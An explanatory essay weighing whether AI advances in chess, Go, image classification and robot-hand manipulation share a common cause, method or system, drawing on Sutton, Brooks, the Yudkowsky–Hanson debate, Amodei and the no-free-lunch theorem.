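# Chess, Go, image classification and dexterous manipulation: one AI progress or separate problems?

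## The four tasks and three meanings of "one progress"

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any person, programs that name the object in a photograph, and, later and with less success, robot hands that grasp objects and use tools. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol four games to one. Image recognition had a closely watched contest, ImageNet, from 2010 to 2017, but robot hands have no comparable date.

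People who follow the field disagree about what connects these results. On the shared-progress view, advances on different tasks come mainly from the same source, cheaper computing power combined with learning methods that work on many problems. On the separate-problems view, each task advances mainly through work and design specific to it, so a record in Go is little help in predicting when a robot will fold a towel. The right way to measure AI depends on which view is correct. If progress has a common source, a single number per year might describe the field fairly well, and success on one task would help to forecast the others. If the tasks are separate, that number would average largely unrelated trends.

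### What each task asks of a machine

A chess program receives the position of the pieces and must return one legal move. The only certain measure of its play is the result of the game, a win, a draw or a loss. Chess suits computers for two reasons. First, players can see all the information they need, as the IBM computer scientist Murray Campbell said of board games in a commentary covered by Scientific American. In poker, by contrast, some of the opponents' cards are hidden. Second, the rules fix exactly which position follows from each move, so a program can play out any sequence of moves inside the computer without error. The rules therefore amount to a perfect simulator, the term researchers use for a program that computes the consequences of actions.

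Go has both of these features. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the program must name the point for its next stone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the two games differ in ways that affect a learning program. The rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board, and rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change them. In chess, pawns move only forward, castling differs between the two sides of the board, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games end in a draw. A design that exploits the regularities of Go has fewer of them to use in chess, so even the two most similar of the four tasks are not quite the same problem.

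In image classification, a program receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Unlike chess and Go, the task has no opponent and no sequence of moves. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a catalogue of AI results compiled at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called this probably the simplest problem in computer vision. The standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems) is ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 labels include "sunglasses" and "suspension bridge".

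In image classification, the feedback comes from labels that people assign, sometimes wrongly. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of about 20% in the labels of the pictures ImageNet uses to test programs. Between 15% and 21% of those pictures also show objects from several classes, although the benchmark accepts only one answer. For the study, annotators relabelled 31,250 pictures and settled on a single label that differed from the old one for 1,894 of them. EVA-02, a specialist classifier trained on ImageNet, matched the new label on 27% of these 1,894 pictures, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts text and images, matched it on 38%. EVA-02 was clearly the better classifier overall, so its weakness on this subset suggests that it had learned some of the labellers' errors.

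Dexterous manipulation means handling objects with a robot hand that has several fingers. The program receives camera images, the measured state of the robot and often an instruction in words, and returns a stream of movement commands for the arm and fingers. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), whose *HandsOn* benchmark consists of simulated manipulation tasks, describe the difficulty as controlling how contacts change during an operation. For example, the robot has to move a computer mouse without clicking it, let go of a lid without knocking it out of line, or set two knobs and keep both at their targets at the same time. Unlike a chess move, a good grasp can fail a second later if the object slips.

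Simulators for robot hands, such as the one HandsOn runs in, only approximate real friction, bending and contact. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave this as the reason the planning methods that had won at board games did not carry over directly to robotics. Those methods needed to know in advance how the world responds to each action.

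| Task | Input | Output | Feedback | Perfect simulator? | Cost of a training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Position of the pieces | One legal move | Win, draw or loss at the end | Yes, the rules | Computer time |
| Go | Position of the stones | A point for the next stone | Win or loss at the end | Yes, the rules | Computer time |
| Image classification | Pixels of one picture | One label from a list | Match with a label that a person chose | Not needed: the answer does not change the picture | A photograph and a person's judgement |
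| Dexterous manipulation | Camera images, robot state, often an instruction | Continuous commands to arm and fingers | Whether the objects reach the goal state and stay there | No, only approximations | A human demonstration, or robot or simulator time |

The last column may be the most important for the dispute. A game program can produce its own examples by playing, and the limit is how many computers its developers can afford. For HandsOn, people steered a simulated hand while wearing gloves that recorded their fingers and trackers that recorded their wrists. They produced 18,000 usable demonstrations totaling about 56 hours, roughly 11 seconds each. Reviewers then checked about a fifth of each batch by hand. Cheaper chips directly cut the price of a chess example but do much less to cut the price of a demonstration that a person has to perform.

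### Networks, training and search

Most of the systems in this dispute contain a neural network, a large mathematical function arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer uses its own parameters to combine the numbers it receives from the previous layer, then passes the results on. The layout of the layers and their connections is the network's architecture, which can build in assumptions about the task. For example, some networks apply the same small pattern detector at every place in the input, which suits photographs and also Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board.

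Training sets the network's parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for millions of examples or more. People fix other settings, called hyperparameters, before training. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each shift. Two teams can use nominally the same training procedure and still do a lot of separate work if each has to search for an architecture and hyperparameters that suit its own task.

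For an image classifier, the target is the human label, and a robot network often learns to copy the movements in human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs neither labels nor demonstrations. The program tries actions, receives a reward that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. In a two-player game, the program can gather this experience through self-play, where it plays both sides and so its opponent improves as it does.

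Board-game programs usually add tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. The number of possible sequences soon exceeds what any computer can examine, so the quality of a search depends on which branches it skips. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues describe, uses a neural network to guide this choice. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, and the search concentrates on the moves that look promising by those numbers. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results. Training also brings its outcome estimate closer to the actual result of the game. The updated network then plays the next games.

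All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games of self-play and another 64 to train the networks. Running a finished system can also take a lot of compute, and there can be a trade-off between training and running. For example, a program that searches longer at each move may not need as strong a network.

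### How to read the scores, and where machines stand in late 2026

Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo ratings. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the formula predicts that player's average score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18. With d = 44, the power of ten is about 0.776 and the expected score about 0.563, so the new version should score about 56 points in 100 games against the old one. Elo ratings have no upper limit, whereas accuracy on ImageNet cannot exceed 100%. The value of an Elo point also varies between games, because frequent draws between strong chess players compress the ratings, as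 Silver and colleagues note. No one has a way to convert a percentage point on ImageNet into Elo points.

Chess programs surpassed humans long ago, and Stockfish's developers say it is stronger than any person even on old or low-end hardware. In Go, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he played with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He had asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

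For image classification, Kisel and colleagues report that EVA-02 is 90% accurate on their relabelled pictures and GPT-4o is 82% accurate, up from 76% for GPT-4o on the old labels. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current general models probably do better.

Manipulation is well behind. Among policies (trained networks that choose a robot's actions) that learned all 50 of HandsOn's core tasks together, the best succeeded in 29.1% of attempts. *DexVerse* (2026), another simulated benchmark, also finds that current methods are far from solving the general problem. Results on selected tasks can look much better. ROBOTERA (2026), which makes robot hands, reports success rates of 60%, 80% and 75% for NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model on three multi-step tasks with physical hands, but the source is a press release about the company's own product.

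### Three things that "one progress" can mean

The claim that AI progress is one thing can mean that the same inputs, such as compute, money and general techniques, drive improvement on all four tasks (a shared cause), that one algorithm learns every task (a shared method), or that a single trained program does them all (a shared system). People easily confuse these meanings, but each can be true when another is false.

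Progress on two tasks can have a shared cause even when the methods differ, as with traditional chess engines and neural image classifiers. The strongest chess programs of 2016 searched many millions of positions per second and judged them with features designed by human experts. A neural image classifier uses neither this kind of search nor expert-designed features. Faster chips help both, because the engine can look further ahead in the same time and the classifier's developers can train a larger network on more pictures.

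Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* makes a related distinction between the overall performance of AI and progress in a particular algorithm. A new record may come from a better algorithm or from running an old one on more hardware. The article also mentions that AlphaGo's search still used some hand-crafted features. "Shared method" is therefore a matter of degree, and a system that looks general may contain parts built for one task.

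AlphaZero is an example of a shared method without a shared system. DeepMind used one algorithm with almost identical settings for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate copy from scratch on each game.

Even when one system performs many tasks, its gains on them may have different causes. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine general language models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts, and grasping remained a persistent problem. The article also covers an experiment by a group called Robocurve, in which an Astra model had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, then in 10 of 10 after Robocurve changed the software through which it controlled the arms, without changing the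 model itself. Ten attempts are few, and the size of the effect may not hold up, but the case illustrates how a general system can improve at one task because someone worked on that task.

Saying that a system can "do" a task is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the system succeeds at the task or only that it attempts it. In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser listed as unsolved the goal "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". Meeting that goal requires success at every task, so a model that merely attempts any task it is given would not qualify.

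People who disagree about whether AI progress is one thing often mean different things by "one progress". Someone cites AlphaZero as evidence that it is, and a critic answers that the copy trained on chess cannot play Go. Both are right, because the first means a shared method and the second a shared system. Or someone credits faster chips with gains in both games and vision, and a critic replies that the two fields use different designs. That reply is about method and doesn't address the claim about a shared cause.

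The shared-progress view, as defined at the start, is a claim about cause, so the separate copies of AlphaZero do not refute it. It would be hard to defend if most gains were like Robocurve's, which came from work on one task while the general ingredients stayed the same. Shared methods and shared systems matter less directly, as ways for one improvement to reach many tasks. A better learning algorithm can help wherever people use it, and a better general model can help at once with every task it is good enough at. When Luo and colleagues tried GPT-6 on their 50 core manipulation tasks, without training it on their demonstrations, it succeeded in 5.2% of attempts.

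## The case that it is one progress

The shared-progress view begins with the price of computing, which falls for everyone who buys chips, whatever they use them for. From there its holders argue in steps:

1. Computing power grows for all fields of AI at once.
2. General methods, above all search and learning, turn more computing power into more skill on almost any task.
3. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first, but systems that rely on general methods eventually overtake it.
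4. New records in chess, Go and image recognition are therefore mostly the same advance, measured on different benchmarks.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His essay includes every part of the argument except the conclusion about benchmarks, which requires a further step.

### Sutton's four cases

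Sutton's explanation is that the best way to improve a program depends on the length of time considered. Over a few years, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, computing power becomes far cheaper. If its price halved every two years, for example, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after ten. Programs that can use the extra power then outperform those that rely on hand-built knowledge, which tends to complicate a program in ways that make the extra power harder to use.

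Deep Blue relied on massive, deep search to play chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. Sutton judges that this effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched effectively at scale and learned from self-play to estimate who was winning.

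Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as the words, from the sounds it produces. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later continued the trend with less built-in knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced earlier methods that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image.

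Chess is weaker evidence than it seems, because learning played little part in Deep Blue and the best engines of 2016 still relied on expert-designed features. Adding computing power did work better than adding chess knowledge, but the programs still contained chess knowledge. The 20-year gap between chess and Go also counts against the idea that one cause should produce records at the same time. Sutton's argument can allow for the gap, because a general method may need much more computation to become strong at one game than at another. But then a shared cause doesn't help much in predicting when the next breakthrough will come. Sutton also chose his cases, and he did not include robotics.

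Sutton's essay mainly supports a shared cause. It supports a shared method only loosely, since search and learning are two broad families of techniques, and it is barely relevant to a shared system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson and still argues for specialised systems. In its example, protein folding, developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good system, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

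### AlphaGo Zero and the argument from simplicity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had made a related argument from a single program, AlphaGo Zero, which was DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo and the forerunner of AlphaZero. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he used it to continue a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could improve very fast and leave the rest of the world behind. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of each domain and special-purpose components from many companies. If so, a program without that knowledge and those components should play worse.

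Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, and they learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero played better with a single network, no handcrafted features and no human games, though it still used tree search. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky stressed the speed of the change. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than every professional.

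He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for narrow tools improving quickly. Success at one game can only show that specialised parts were unnecessary in that game, so the argument for shared progress needs a second task.

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter called Zvi expected the method to work on chess with almost no modification. Another, gjm, doubted it, because the chess board is small, counting the pieces gives a good idea of who is ahead, and fast search handles tactics well. Less than two months later, DeepMind published AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish within a day of training. This result is good evidence because informed people had disagreed about what would happen.

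After the match, gjm asked how much of the win came from hardware, and roughly estimated that AlphaZero had 5,000 times the processing power of Stockfish, or a little over 12 doublings. If each doubling were worth 20 Elo points to Stockfish, equal hardware would have gained it about 240 points. It would then have an expected score of 0.8 against the Stockfish that played the match, slightly better than AlphaZero managed. The estimate equates very different kinds of operation, and the 20-point figure is a guess. Still, the match showed that one method could learn both games, not that this method used computing power better than a specialised chess program.

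### From Go to language models

Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, made the argument apply much more widely. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, used the transformer, a standard architecture in which the network learns which parts of its input to combine.

After GPT-3 appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it seemed to apply again. A simple, off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of compute had beaten all sorts of specialised algorithms without further training on their tasks, and a year later a bigger version did substantially better. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of the others, since GPT-3 did not hold the record on many individual tasks. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern concluded more generally that neural networks absorb data and compute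 and show new abilities as they grow.

Yudkowsky later claimed GPT-3 as support too, saying that such systems were simpler in design and generalised further than even he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which quotes this claim, checks both men's predictions against the text of their debate. The reviewer could not find a clear version of this prediction there, and favours Hanson on several other points. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have incompatible designs, so that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Hanson had expected designs to standardise and improvements to spread. The reviewer judges that they did, since a better transformer would help with speech, language and images alike. Hanson had also given more weight to falling hardware costs.

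So the shared-progress view draws on both sides of that debate. It combines Yudkowsky's emphasis on simple, general designs with Hanson's emphasis on cheap hardware and the spread of improvements.

Language models fit the third step of the argument less well, because developers train them on a large share of what people have written. According to the same review, the paper on Google's PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), Sutton called language models both a way of using massive computation and a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

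GPT-3 is the first case here that supports the idea of a shared system, because one trained network handled many tasks. But all of those tasks were text tasks, so success at them is weak evidence about dexterous manipulation.

### Brooks's reply: the human work moved

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that successful systems still contained human ingenuity, but that people were applying it in other places, which Sutton had not counted.

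Brooks's best example is image classification, which is also on Sutton's list. The image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which reuse their pattern detectors across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep, but he advises researchers not to build in simple ideas about space or symmetries, and convolution is such an idea.

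Brooks added that for most problems, a person still had to design a suitable network and way to train it. Data also took human work. He cited a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in changing light. Developers could try to teach a network this with a huge set of labelled pictures, but in his view they would be building the knowledge in through the labels.

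Brooks renewed the argument in 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that the successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language all depended on preparation specific to each case, and he expects robot hands to need the same. In speech recognition, he writes, engineers usually process the microphone signal before the system learns from it. They boost the high frequencies, cut the signal into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, with techniques that came partly from telephone engineering.

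A defender can answer that Sutton and Brooks are counting different things. Sutton objects to built-in knowledge of the task, such as chess strategy or the anatomy of the throat, but not to ingenuity in the learning algorithm. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation with Sutton and the co-founder of his company Oak Lab, Sutton says that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) also separates his essay from the popular slogan that scale is all you need, and argues that scale is necessary but cannot explain recent progress by itself. This is compatible with the shared-progress view, which only says that advances come *mainly* from a common source.

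The dispute therefore depends on whether people can reuse the human work. If engineers design a network once and others apply it to photographs and to Go, the engineers' ingenuity is part of the common source of progress. If every task needs its own design, Brooks's objection supports the separate-problems view. Among his examples, convolution suits both photographs and Go, while cutting sound into frames helps with speech in any language but not with controlling a robot hand.

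Later work on network design favours the defender. Gwern's bibliography includes Image GPT, in which the same kind of transformer that learns text learned to complete pictures from sequences of pixels. This is some evidence that not every kind of data needs a special network. Gwern also judged automated architecture search, where a computer tries many network designs, a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. But Gwern added that tweaked convolutional networks had overtaken some good ideas, such as training a single model on several kinds of data, which had long lacked the data and compute to succeed. A team with a fixed budget may therefore be right to tune for its own task even if Sutton is right about the long run.

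Brooks also disputed the premise about computing power. He reported that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Developers kept increasing the total by spending more, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. But growth that comes from spending weakens the claim that computing power grows for all fields at once, because a bigger budget benefits only the field that receives it, while a cheaper chip benefits every field. If investors fund language models and not robot hands, the two fields no longer share the same input.

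The case for one progress is weakest on data, because nobody can reuse HandsOn's human demonstrations to train a Go program. Sutton agrees with much of this criticism. He told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data (artificial training examples) was a big mistake, and Javed added that human experts still have to decide which examples are good. They want systems to learn continually from their own experience, which is easy to arrange in a board game but much harder with a physical hand.

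### The view in 2025 and 2026

Sutton told Patel that search and learning had worked better than built-in human knowledge. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

The broadest recent statement of this case comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 he said that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute" (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He had meant it to cover robotics and game-playing programs as well as language. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little, and that the important factors are the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal that still works at very large scale, and methods that keep the calculation numerically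 stable.

Amodei sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning that developers had earlier found when training models to predict text. On mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks, he said, performance rises with the logarithm of training:

score ≈ a + b × log(amount of training)

Here a and b are constants for a given task. Each doubling of training adds the same number of points, at least until the score nears its maximum. The formula also fits a more careful version of the shared-progress view, in which two tasks can improve for the same reason but have very different values of b, so one can advance quickly while the other barely moves.

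Amodei also expects broad training to produce general skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the internet. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build so many separate training exercises for office software such as Slack. Amodei replied that Anthropic's aim is to cover enough variety for the model to generalise, not to teach each skill separately. He was slightly less certain about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

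Amodei sells the products of this approach, and part of his evidence comes from inside his own company. His list also includes a large and varied stock of data. Compute can move from one field to another, but a stock of text does not supply examples of robot movements. Even if the "blob" is the same everywhere, it may have far less to learn from in manipulation.

### What should be true if the view is right

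Four predictions follow from these arguments, and they test different meanings of "one progress".

| Prediction | Meaning it tests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Little retuning: a method that works on one task works on another with few changes | Shared method | Each new task needs its own long search for an architecture and hyperparameters |
| Converging designs: the best systems for different tasks become more alike | Shared method | The best systems stay different even as compute grows |
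| Transfer: training on one task improves performance on others | Shared system | Joint training gives no better results than separate training |
| Linked trends: different tasks speed up and slow down together as the common inputs change | Shared cause | One field stalls for years while others with similar compute and data advance |

Not everyone who holds the view accepts all four. Amodei expects transfer, but Sutton told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". Sutton thinks that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that worked. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero, had to learn each game separately. Sutton answered that the idea behind MuZero was fully general and that its developers had not been aiming for one agent across all games. A failure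 of transfer would therefore weaken Amodei's version of the view much more than Sutton's.

Almost any two things that improve over time will correlate. Years in which one field suddenly sped up or stalled are therefore more informative than the general rise in judging whether two fields are linked.

Supporters of the view can also defend it against any bad result by saying that the lagging task has not yet had enough compute or data. That may well be true of manipulation. But the claim is testable only if someone states beforehand how much would be enough, or at least names the task and the expected outcome before the experiment, as Zvi did with chess.

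## The case that each task is its own problem

The separate-problems view has a strong form and a moderate form. In the strong form, skill at different tasks comes from different tools, or from systems that each specialize in one task, so success at Go is weak evidence about anything else. In the moderate form, researchers can apply one learning method to many tasks, but each resulting program can do only the task it was built for.

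### Hanson's many tools

Robin Hanson defended the strong form in 2017, in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero. He pointed out that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Computers sort lists better than any person. Linear regression, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others, can also outdo people with little more than standard matrix arithmetic. Yet all these tools together were nowhere near covering the range of work that people do, and Hanson had estimated that at past rates it might take centuries to get there. He praised AlphaGo Zero but counted it as one more such tool, and he doubted that it was the last one the field needed.

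His explanation was that programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools, and the combinations become so complicated that managing them is usually the main job. A better design can matter a lot within a single tool, but he thought that in a system with broad abilities it matters much less than a mass of complicated detail.

Hanson, an economist, had made a related point in an earlier exchange about Go programs. He argued that most of the value of innovation, in software as elsewhere, comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. A reader offered an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that beat the human champion had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many smaller ones supplied the rest. This is decent evidence that progress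 comes in small pieces, but it doesn't show whether those pieces would have helped with any other game. If they would have, the example doesn't support the view that each task is a separate problem.

Hanson admitted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. He thought the best evidence was how complex a system must be to be both strong and broad, as the human brain arguably is. AlphaGo Zero was strong but very narrow, so he considered its simplicity weak evidence.

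Some readers thought Hanson was discounting AlphaGo Zero too heavily. Earlier game programs had captured the structure of a game through complicated combinations of parts, and AlphaGo Zero did without most of them, so these readers saw it as replacing several tools rather than adding one more. Neural networks had also already changed image recognition and the playing of Atari video games, so one reader counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth piece of evidence rather than the first. Another, who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky, said that a long record of AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity would count strongly against Hanson.

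Hanson's view also differs from the claim that tasks are separate. Another commenter observed that a carpenter's toolbox contains saws and drills, each useful for many jobs, and no tool specifically for building wardrobes. If AI consists of tools like that, a better tool benefits every task that uses it, which is close to the shared-progress view. Hanson's view supports the claim that tasks are separate only if most improvement comes from the combinations of tools and the detail.

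Large language models come closer to Hanson's standard than any Go program does, because they can do many different tasks. Their simple network design is evidence against his view, though the work that goes into their training data somewhat supports it.

### Specialists on a limited budget

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue for the strong form on different grounds. They accept Sutton's lesson but favour systems that each concentrate on one task. AlphaGo Zero had little built-in knowledge of Go and trained on nothing else, which fits poorly with Hanson's view but is what they would expect.

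Their main argument is that a developer who spreads a finite amount of energy over more tasks has less for each, and over infinitely many tasks the share falls to zero. They compare this to biology, where a generalist organism has traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for one. The analogy is loose because a programmer can copy a better learning algorithm in an afternoon, while a species can't normally copy a useful trait from another species.

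Multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, gives the argument more substance. It can help if the tasks share an underlying structure, but it can also make performance worse, which researchers call negative transfer. The network may not have enough capacity for all the tasks, or one task's training examples may push a parameter up while another's push it down.

A toy calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a developer divides a training budget B equally among four tasks, and each unit of training on one task is worth t units on each of the others. Then

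effective training per task = (B/4) × (1 + 3t)

If t is 0, each task gets a quarter of what a specialist would give it, a loss of two doublings. If t is negative, each task gets even less. If t is 1, the general system loses nothing. So the specialist does better whenever t is below 1, as the four researchers say.

But this assumes that the specialist has enough useful training data to use all of B. A chess program does, since it generates its own games, but a robot hand may run out of demonstrations after 0.1B. The specialist then stops at 0.1B, while a general system that uses the same demonstrations and trains on other tasks with the remaining 0.9B reaches 0.1B + 0.9tB, which is more for any positive t. The resource argument is therefore strongest for board games and weakest for tasks with little data, provided that training on other tasks helps at all.

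*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of specialisation. AlphaFold owed its large gains to training and design choices made for that one task. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. AlphaFold shows that concentrating on one domain can work extremely well, but it is one success, not a comparison between a specialist and a general system with equal resources.

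The four researchers also allow an exception that makes their claim harder to test. They write that a general system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". They have in mind networks with a router, which sends each input to only some of the parameters, and they count such networks as evidence for specialisation. A supporter of shared progress could count the same networks as a shared system, because one training run produces all the parts and a better training method improves all of them. Unless both sides agree beforehand how to classify such a network, its success can't settle the disagreement.

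They propose systems that learn new tasks quickly, and they expect these systems to start from generic knowledge acquired from unlabelled data. So they argue against one program that does everything, but many specialist programs could still improve from a common source.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

For mathematical support the four researchers turn to a theorem that Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved about search. A search algorithm in their sense looks for a good point in a finite set by trying points one at a time. A problem is a function f that gives each point a value from a finite list. The algorithm, a, chooses the next untried point using only the points and values it has seen so far. After m tries it has a sequence of values, which they write as d_m^y. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

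Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₂)

Each P is the probability that the algorithm finds that particular sequence on problem f, and the sum covers every possible f. So if success depends only on the values found, all algorithms perform equally well on average across all problems. An algorithm that climbs towards higher values is no better on average at finding the highest point than one that descends.

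A case small enough to check by hand makes this clear. Three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a row, and each holds a prize (1) or nothing (0). Two rules each open A first, then one other box. If A holds a prize, the neighbour rule opens B next, and if A is empty, it opens C. The contrary rule does the opposite.

| Contents of A, B, C | Prizes found by the neighbour rule | Prizes found by the contrary rule |
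|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Across all eight arrangements, the two rules find the same number of prizes, as they must. Now suppose that in the real world similar values tend to sit next to each other, so that 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur. On the remaining six arrangements, the neighbour rule finds seven prizes and the contrary rule finds five. The neighbour rule does worse on the two excluded arrangements, finding one prize to the contrary rule's three, but this doesn't matter if those arrangements never occur.

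Wolpert and Macready make the same point in general terms. If P(f) is the probability that the world presents problem f, an algorithm's chance of seeing a given sequence is

P(d_m^y | m, a) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a) × P(f)

How well an algorithm does depends on how "aligned" it is with the problems that actually come up. For example, years of research on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms that suit the versions researchers care about.

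The theorem supports the resource argument less than its proponents suggest. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* presents the division of finite energy as another way to frame the theorem. But Wolpert and Macready count only how many different points an algorithm tries and explicitly leave out measures such as running time, so an argument about energy needs separate support. The theorem also doesn't rule out one algorithm that beats its rivals at chess, Go, image classification and manipulation together, since those four could all belong to the part of the problem space where that algorithm does better.

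### Whether real tasks share enough structure

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real tasks do have a lot in common. They start from a version of the theorem for programs that learn from labelled examples. Averaged over every possible way of assigning two labels, any such program is right about 50% of the time on examples it has not seen. They object that almost all of those labellings are random noise, which nobody could learn.

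The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program. For a random string of n bits, the probability that its complexity is n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k). With k = 21 this is about one in a million, so hardly any random strings can be shortened by even 21 bits. Real datasets can be shortened a great deal. So the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem is over problems almost entirely unlike the ones people have.

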